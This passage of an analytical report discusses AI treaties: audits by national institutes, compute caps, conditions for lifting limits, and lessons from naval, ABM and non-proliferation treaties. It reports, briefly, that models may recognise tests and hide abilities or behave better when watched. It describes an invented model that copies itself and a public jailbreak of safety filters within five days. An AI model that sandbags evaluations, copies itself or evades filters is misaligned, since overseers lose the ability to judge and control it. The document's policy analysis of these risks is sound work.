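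To gather evidence, the institutes would get more access to a model than ordinary users have. Full access lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal calculations, and train it further to test for hidden abilities. The institutes could also ask the developer for a safety case. Accredited private firms would check the developer's security and its "safety culture", a nuclear industry term for how seriously staff take safety in practice.

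Suppose the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, so Heron, the invented model that copies itself when told to, needs an audit. The auditors find that it can copy itself and that its developer guards the weights well. Under a capability line, the first finding would be enough to decide the case. Under the conditional treaty, the institute would have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and two competent institutes could easily disagree.

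The proposal also words the test in two ways. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and development should pause if they "determine" that it does. Both wordings give the same result when the evidence is clear. After an inconclusive audit, development would stop under the first wording but continue under the second. Inconclusive audits will probably be common, so negotiators would need to choose one wording.

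They would also have to settle whose institute decides. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on its own country's models, because those tests require security clearance. The United States and China would then each judge their own models and have to accept the other's verdict. An institute might well hesitate to halt its own country's leading company, especially if it suspected its counterpart of being lenient. When the proposal was published, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

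An international body could reduce that suspicion through inspections, but each state would still be responsible for enforcing a pause at home. The proposal does not specify what the other parties could do if a government ignored its own institute, or how work would resume after a pause. Presumably the developer would fix the problem and ask for another audit.

The audits would cover loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use. The Existential Risk Observatory left mass unemployment and extreme inequality for later work, along with "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence. AI that reliably obeyed its owners could therefore pass the audits even if it took most people's jobs.

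### Whether audits can find the danger

The whole treaty depends on its audits, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are weak. They quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. Real audits are also narrow. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), for example, the institute tested only whether models would sabotage AI safety research, in a limited set of scenarios.

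Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, thinks that failing such a test for a dangerous capability means a model is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes may still be harmless, because answering biology questions is much easier than helping an amateur build a weapon. He wants tests so demanding that a pass would persuade almost anyone to support a pause. Such tests suit a treaty in which the institutes have to show danger. If developers have to show safety, they need a different kind of evidence, ideally an explanation of how the model reaches its conclusions, which nobody can yet give.

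The reassuring half of Righetti's argument also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Models increasingly recognise tests, and could hide an ability or behave better when they do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that the newest model they tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was the best in its family at telling tests from real use. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on what they do.

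Imperfect audits could still be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that institutes audit 200 models, ten of them dangerous. The audits catch eight of the ten and wrongly flag one in ten of the safe models. The institutes would then pause 27 models, 19 of them safe, and pass two dangerous ones. That would be a respectable record if the dangerous models were like faulty products that their makers could recall. It would be much less reassuring if one uncontrollable system were enough to cause a catastrophe. The institutes could demand stronger evidence of safety, but they would then pause even more safe models, and companies and voters would notice those delays much more readily than any disaster the pauses had prevented.

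### When to lift a limit

A compute cap avoids some of this, because it applies from the first day without anyone having to judge a model. The difficulty comes later, when governments have to decide whether it is safe to raise the cap. Finke calls the trigger for such an increase a relaxation condition.

Finke assumes a cap like MIRI's, signed by China and the members of NATO, with some countries outside the treaty. No party can switch off another's chips, so each complies mainly to protect its reputation. A party that saw no lawful way out might cheat.

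Existing treaties are not much help. Finke looked at nine agreements on weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a country may leave before the goal has been reached. Finke therefore proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition:

- Accuracy: the condition should track the real risk, even when companies are working hard to satisfy it on paper and opponents are working to keep it unmet.
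- Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell when the parties have met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a country should have a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- Precedent: something similar should have worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke's paper grades seven kinds of condition. Finke expects that if governments came to fear AI as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, they would put accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

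| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
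| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

These grades are one author's judgements, and the paper's text contradicts the table once, by rating precedent as low for a treaty with no relaxation condition. It is still believable that, as a general pattern, no condition gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability.

A time limit is the easiest condition to check, but the date gives no information about the risk, and companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the final year preparing for enormous training runs. Governments could also easily check whether a global AI project existed, but its existence would not show whether anyone had solved alignment. If lifting the cap required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

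The medium grade for an absence of incidents looks too high. A few incident-free years under a cap are weak evidence about what would happen without the cap, as Finke acknowledges. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. By preparedness, Finke means both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, including cyberattacks and job losses. A council of experts might judge this progress by estimating the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. Governments might not accept the council's judgment, particularly if they worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

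The council could instead judge narrower technical questions, such as whether a system resists people who try to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes one such test, which Anthropic ran on its safety filters. In about 3,000 hours, no tester found a way to get harmful answers in all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people succeeded within five days. If the first result had been a condition for relaxing the cap, governments might have raised the cap that week.

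Finke recommends putting off the choice. The cap would apply at once and the agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events gave it reason to.

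This approach is modeled on the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries committed mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI moves too fast for governments to postpone the limits, so Finke sets them at the start and postpones the conditions for relaxing them. Five years of working under a cap should also show how much the cap slows safety research, which nobody can measure now.

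MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might lift the restrictions once alignment research was a strong field with years of success and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

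Their first two conditions could be very hard to meet under their own cap, because researchers would build up their record on fairly weak models and might learn little about superintelligence from succeeding with those. Plan A allows expert-level AI first partly to get around this problem, but the drawback is that such AI would then exist.

### Deadlock and withdrawal

The US and China may never agree that a condition has been met. Under Finke's plan, the treaty ends unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to be rid of the cap could reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to end. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a smaller group of signatories approve the conditions, which would weaken this tactic but might put off a country outside the group.

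MIRI's draft seems to favor whoever wants to keep the cap, because any lasting change needs the consent of both governments. But an unchanged cap allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. If efficiency rises threefold a year, the parties would have to cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to hold new models at the same capability. Sixteen H100 chips could do that much training in about three days, and it is below the level at which MIRI's inspectors would start monitoring. If a research ban held the gain to 1.3-fold a year, a cut to about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period would be enough.

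Scher and colleagues provide for such cuts. The technical body could test models trained under the treaty to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. Its director-general could tighten a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the US or China could veto its approval. If either government wanted more capable AI, it could block the cuts and wait for better methods to make AI more capable under the existing cap, without having to persuade anyone to raise it.

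Parties can also leave. Finke bases a four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to act by the time the data centre was finished. Most of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice.

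The remaining parties would have little time to respond. A country that left with 100,000 H100s could, at full speed, finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, in about four more months. MIRI's draft requires a country to give a year's notice and give up its large chip clusters before it leaves. These terms are safer for the other parties but make it much harder to get a government to sign.

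Even if a treaty has no exit clause, a country can sometimes withdraw under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties because of a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

Some parties may also cheat. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, considers any AI treaty vulnerable because the winner of a race to superintelligence could gain so much. Manheim proposes a widely endorsed public declaration that cheats should lose more than they gain. A superintelligence with roughly human values would know of the declaration and might refuse to reward the people who had broken a treaty to build it. This could make a government hesitate to cheat, but only if it expected its AI to care more about the declaration than about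 its owner's orders. Manheim accepts that the declaration is not enough by itself.

### Arms treaties and future technology

States have tried before to limit technology that did not yet exist. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, no new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, whatever its design. The parties listed their largest ships and agreed to notify each other when they replaced one.

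Finke mistakenly says that Japan decided after 24 years to end the treaty. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and a party that wanted to end it then had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired on 31 December 1936, just under 15 years after it was signed. By then several parties had broken it outright or in spirit.

For more than a decade, the treaty's numerical limits constrained ships that nobody had designed when it was signed, but they worked less well as limits on naval power. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could have, and navies built a lot of cruisers at the maximum size. It also capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers but didn't limit their aircraft, which were slow biplanes in 1922. In 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers sank American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Training methods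 may likewise make AI more capable under a compute cap, and MIRI's research ban is in effect an attempt to limit those methods as well as compute.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the US and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, later reduced to one. To cover future technology, they added a statement that if defences "based on other physical principles" appeared, they would discuss specific limits on them. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which hoped to put missile defences in space, argued that the treaty let it develop and test such systems before any limits were agreed. The Soviet government and many members of the US Senate rejected that reading. A phrase such as "improve itself" in an AI treaty could easily lead to a similar dispute, because no government will know which reading suits it until the technology arrives.

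The US ended the ABM Treaty over a threat from outside it. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept the US from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states with missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has nearly the same withdrawal clause, so a party could make nearly the same argument if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

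The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, deals with a weapon that already existed, so its drafters found it much easier to define what they were limiting. They could not know which countries would later be able to build one. The treaty lets members run civil reactors under inspection, and some of the same skills and materials are useful for a bomb. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that only one day of the three months' notice remained (Finke gives the notice period as six months). Many members do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

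A country that keeps large data centres under an AI treaty would be in a similar position, because it could lawfully hold most of what it needs to break out. Scher and colleagues therefore want a withdrawing country to hand over its chips before the withdrawal takes effect, though they concede that sanctions failed to stop North Korea.

The same treaty also offers some support for Finke's plan. It had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to continue, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. By then they had 25 years of experience with a weapon whose dangers were well understood, whereas Finke's signatories would have to decide after five years, about AI that their treaty had prevented anyone from building.

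## Planning before the limit is known

Governments, companies and employers make plans that last for years, so they can't wait for negotiators to settle how capable AI may lawfully become, but they can prepare for a few plausible outcomes. A treaty could freeze AI at the models that exist on signing day, which is close to what MIRI's draft would do. It could stop development just short of automated AI research. Or, like Plan A, it could permit AI as good as the top human experts.

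### Three places to stop

A freeze would be the easiest limit to plan around, because people already use most of the AI that would stay lawful. A columnist at Semafor argues that today's capabilities are enough to drive years of innovation and growth, given more data centres. The leading AI companies use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve the public, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. If a freeze ended that development, they could more than double the computing they sell. But they would have to compete on price and service rather than on better models, and investors who had paid for the promise of stronger AI would lose money.

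For employers, the main obstacle might be their own caution. In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* predicted that this alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control. Governments would need inspectors and a register of chips from the first day. They would also have to explain to voters why any cures that stronger AI might have found must wait.

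Under a freeze, safety researchers could study the same models for years without their results going out of date, but they would have no stronger models to test their methods on. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. A pause therefore achieves much more if AI can do a large part of the research. Only existing models could help then, and the treaty would have to set aside computing power for them.

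Stopping just short of automated AI research would be harder to plan for, because people disagree about how near that point is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central to its research. But thezvi reports that the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks AI at Anthropic has already crossed that company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The same treaty might let OpenAI continue for a while and require Anthropic to cut back.

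Companies would also have foreign inspectors in their offices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors could read company messages, code and computing records, and question staff. They could also limit how long agents work unattended and stop AI from starting training runs. The developer of Heron, the invented model that runs most of the experiments for its own successor, would have to put people back in charge of those experiments. That would be a large loss. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

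AI Frontiers expects inspection to leak few secrets that spies could not steal anyway. Carlsmith thinks the leading country's security services would be very reluctant to accept inspection, because anything a foreign inspector learned could speed up a rival's hidden project. Carlsmith is probably right about how they would react, even if the secrets are as poorly protected as AI Frontiers believes.

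A ban on automated research could also stop useful safety work, which needs many of the same skills. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Negotiators would probably want an exemption for such work, and inspectors would then have to tell it apart from research that makes AI more capable. Meanwhile, employers would see AI keep improving, probably more slowly than now, without knowing when it would reach the limit.

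If a treaty permitted expert-level AI, governments' biggest task would be supporting people who had lost their jobs, who make up most of the workforce in Plan A's scenario. Governments would also need a lot more electricity. The Institute for Progress cites a projection that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US power by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. But a large majority of Americans oppose having an AI data centre in their area.

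AI companies would need far better security at this level, because anyone who stole an expert-level model could use it to build stronger ones. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, puts the cost of a highly secure data centre at $277–345 million. Safety researchers would spend much of their time checking work done by AI. Before AI systems knew as much as they did, they would need ways to detect when those systems were deliberately giving bad advice. Employers could no longer assume that any desk job, including management jobs, would need a person.

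### Which preparations are worth making anyway

Some preparations would be useful wherever the treaty stopped, and others would suit only one outcome.

| Preparation | Freeze | Just short of automated research | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, chip records and trained inspectors | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Protecting model weights and important software | Useful | Useful | Useful |
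| Contracts to keep today's models running for decades | Useful | Little use | Little use |
| Hiring many more people to develop new models | Little use | Useful | Little use |
| A public income to replace most wages | Little use | Little use | Useful |

Inspectors and chip records are useful in every case because any limit must be checked. No treaty could control stolen weights, however capable the model. The value of the last three preparations depends on which outcome occurs, so it makes sense to design them now and delay most of the spending.

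The Institute for Progress used a similar test in August 2026. The month before, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI development. In reply, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, proposed 23 measures that they think the US would be unlikely to regret. They wanted each measure to meet five criteria:

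- It restricts only work that could lead to serious, irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or is clearly useful anyway, if automated research turns out to be unlikely or safe.
- It does not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

Under one of the measures, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI, would write guidelines for very rapid AI progress. The guidelines would include thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI that does AI research and state how much human oversight such research needs. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would consider moving chips and researchers to other work, such as making models safer, strengthening society's defences or getting existing AI to more people. The institute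 gives no figures for the thresholds and does not claim that automated research is already dangerous enough to justify the move.

Fist and colleagues also remain unsure that slowing down would do more good than harm, especially since governments might regulate badly. They want to prepare partly because they fear that after a serious incident, frightened voters might demand a crude response from an unprepared government, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also hold back harmless uses of AI. Their version of pacing could still allow much faster progress than today's, as long as AI didn't make a leap like Claude Mythos every day.

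By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical ways to verify how others use AI chips. The institute proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. It worries that until the technical methods mature, governments could check each other only by intrusive means such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres, so an attempt to slow AI might become an attempt to stop it. AI Frontiers replies that human inspectors would be enough for a first agreement, as they were when Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases.

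One group of measures is harder to call low-regret, because it is good preparation if there is no treaty but risky if there is one. The institute wants the US to extend its lead over China from about eight months now to perhaps more than two years, which would give American companies more room to slow down. A reader of the institute's proposals objected that this presumably also means continuing the work that the plan is meant to restrain. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A longer lead might make that threat more effective, but it would also give China more reason to fear that a deal would keep it in second place.

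### Building the brakes first

In March 2026, Carlsmith made a stronger case for preparing. Making AI safe takes time, and there may be situations in which humanity survives only by slowing AI down to get that time. Anyone who thinks such situations are realistic should therefore want the ability to restrain AI, even if they would not use it today. Carlsmith calls developing this ability "building the brakes". The decision to use it can wait for better evidence, but the ability has to exist before that evidence arrives.

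Carlsmith mainly envisions restraining AI development in stages rather than through a single long pause. At each new level of capability, developers would have to meet a safety standard before going further. The standard would also depend on the downsides of further delay at that point. This approach requires support for safety research and a way to approve the next stage, both of which a simple ban lacks.

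The main objection is that building the means to restrain AI development could be harmful. An organisation strong enough to stop American and Chinese AI projects might use that power for other things. Restraint could also let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones, and it would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that safe AI might remove, such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith accepts all of these as real drawbacks and thinks they might sometimes outweigh the benefits.

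Restraint might not last long either. If training methods kept improving at their past rate, a cheat with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years. Carlsmith therefore thinks a pause of a few years is much more feasible than one of several decades. The first few years should also be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest safety improvements then.

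The institute and Carlsmith both want governments to prepare before they decide, but they differ on how burdensome the preparations can be. The institute requires a measure to impose little burden or be useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. Carlsmith assumes that loss of control is a serious possibility and would accept burdensome measures against it. A shared method for checking data centres meets both standards, but an international body with the power to halt a project might well meet only Carlsmith's.

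### A rule for choosing the line

Governments that have brakes still need to decide when to use them. A cautious government could allow the next step in capability as long as

B > p × H

where B is the benefit of the step, p is the chance that it crosses into danger, and H is the harm if it does. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1,000, the two sides are equal when p is 1%. The government should stop once it thinks the chance is higher than that.

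The rule applies even though nobody knows p exactly. If a government thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, it should use the average, 2.55%, which is high enough that it should stop. Small chances also add up over several steps. Five steps with a 0.9% chance each would all pass the test, but the combined chance is about 4.4%, which voters might reject if asked about all five at once.

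Two states can apply the rule correctly and choose different lines. In the table, the time horizon doubles at each step, starting from the 27 hours that the best public models now reach. The chances are invented, with State B's estimates set at four times State A's.

| Step | Time horizon after the step | Chance of danger, State A | Chance of danger, State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 hours | 0.1% | 0.4% |
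| 2 | 108 hours | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 216 hours | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 432 hours | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 864 hours | 1.6% | 6.4% |

With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1,000, State A stops after step 4 and State B after step 2. If each state can veto further steps, the treaty stops at 108 hours, and State A gives up two steps it considers worthwhile.

The states may also disagree about the benefit. Suppose State B is behind in AI and values each step at 40 because it would help the state catch up. State B accepts any chance below 4%, so it too stops after step 4, even though it thinks AI is four times as dangerous as State A does. A government's willingness to continue is therefore poor evidence of how safe it thinks AI is.

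Each state's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if the rival gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too, since that lowers the risk and lets your country shape what follows. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, and victory is probably not worth that.

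Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Both countries do best if both hold back, and once they do, neither gains by rushing. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the deal whatever the other does. Cooperation is more likely in a stag hunt, but it depends on both governments believing in the danger. A government that thinks the risk is close to zero will rush anyway, and a rival that expects this will rush as well.

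A government that has stopped AI development also needs to know when to resume it. Carlsmith weighs the benefits of another year of delay against its harms. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe that does not involve AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Safety research could probably achieve that for at least a few years. But if the risk had already fallen to 1% and another year would reduce it only to 0.95%, waiting would do more harm than good. On this view, a treaty that demanded near-certainty before lifting its limit could keep the limit for too long.

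### What a slow negotiation costs

AI will keep improving while governments negotiate. An 18-month negotiation, which would be quick for an arms treaty, covers five doublings of the time horizon at the 3.6-month rate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026):

18 ÷ 3.6 = 5, and 2^5 = 32

The horizon would rise 32-fold, from 27 hours to 864, or more than five working months. In the example, AI would pass State B's line after about seven months and State A's after about 14. By the time the two governments signed, both would want to prohibit models that companies were already using. Freezing AI at the level it had reached by then would permit AI that neither government considered safe.

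The Institute for Progress still used a doubling time of seven months in August. At that rate, there would be a roughly sixfold rise in 18 months, to about 160 hours. AI would then be past State B's line but well below State A's. Governments therefore need a good estimate of the pace before they set a timetable for talks.

They could also make delay less harmful by halting development while they negotiate, as Plan A does. If China refused, the US could slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would then be less likely to take the lead than many people expect. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects that limiting American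 companies' computing power, or their use of AI for research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

ChinaTalk also considers having companies wait longer before releasing finished models. This would probably preserve the American lead, but it would not help negotiators much, because the companies would keep building stronger models in private.

### If progress is slower than it looks

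Slow talks are less worrying to people who doubt that AI is close to any dangerous level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark scores with figures for real work at two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

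Some of this gap comes from the high success rate. OpenAI's figures also show agents completing nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, so the horizon at a 50% success rate is probably around two hours, still far below 27 hours. Benchmark times also come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times as fast.

A large gap can close quickly, though. As Naam notes, even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which would take about two years at METR's rate. Naam's more important claim is that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than the forecasts predicted. The evidence is a few months of data from OpenAI, a short period on which to base a trend.

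AI also does much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. If deciding what to research stays difficult for AI, people will keep directing research for a long time. The Institute for Progress adds that even full automation might only sustain the present rate of progress, because chips or data could run short or each discovery could take more effort than the last.

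Someone who finds this persuasive will use a low p in the stopping rule and see a freeze as giving up real benefits to avoid a remote danger. A line at automated research is easier for them to accept, since they don't expect anyone to reach it soon. Fist and Khan therefore hope that explicit thresholds will help the two camps compromise, since much of the camps' disagreement is about how far automation can go. The sceptics would still have to pay for inspections from the first day, even if no company ever came near the line.
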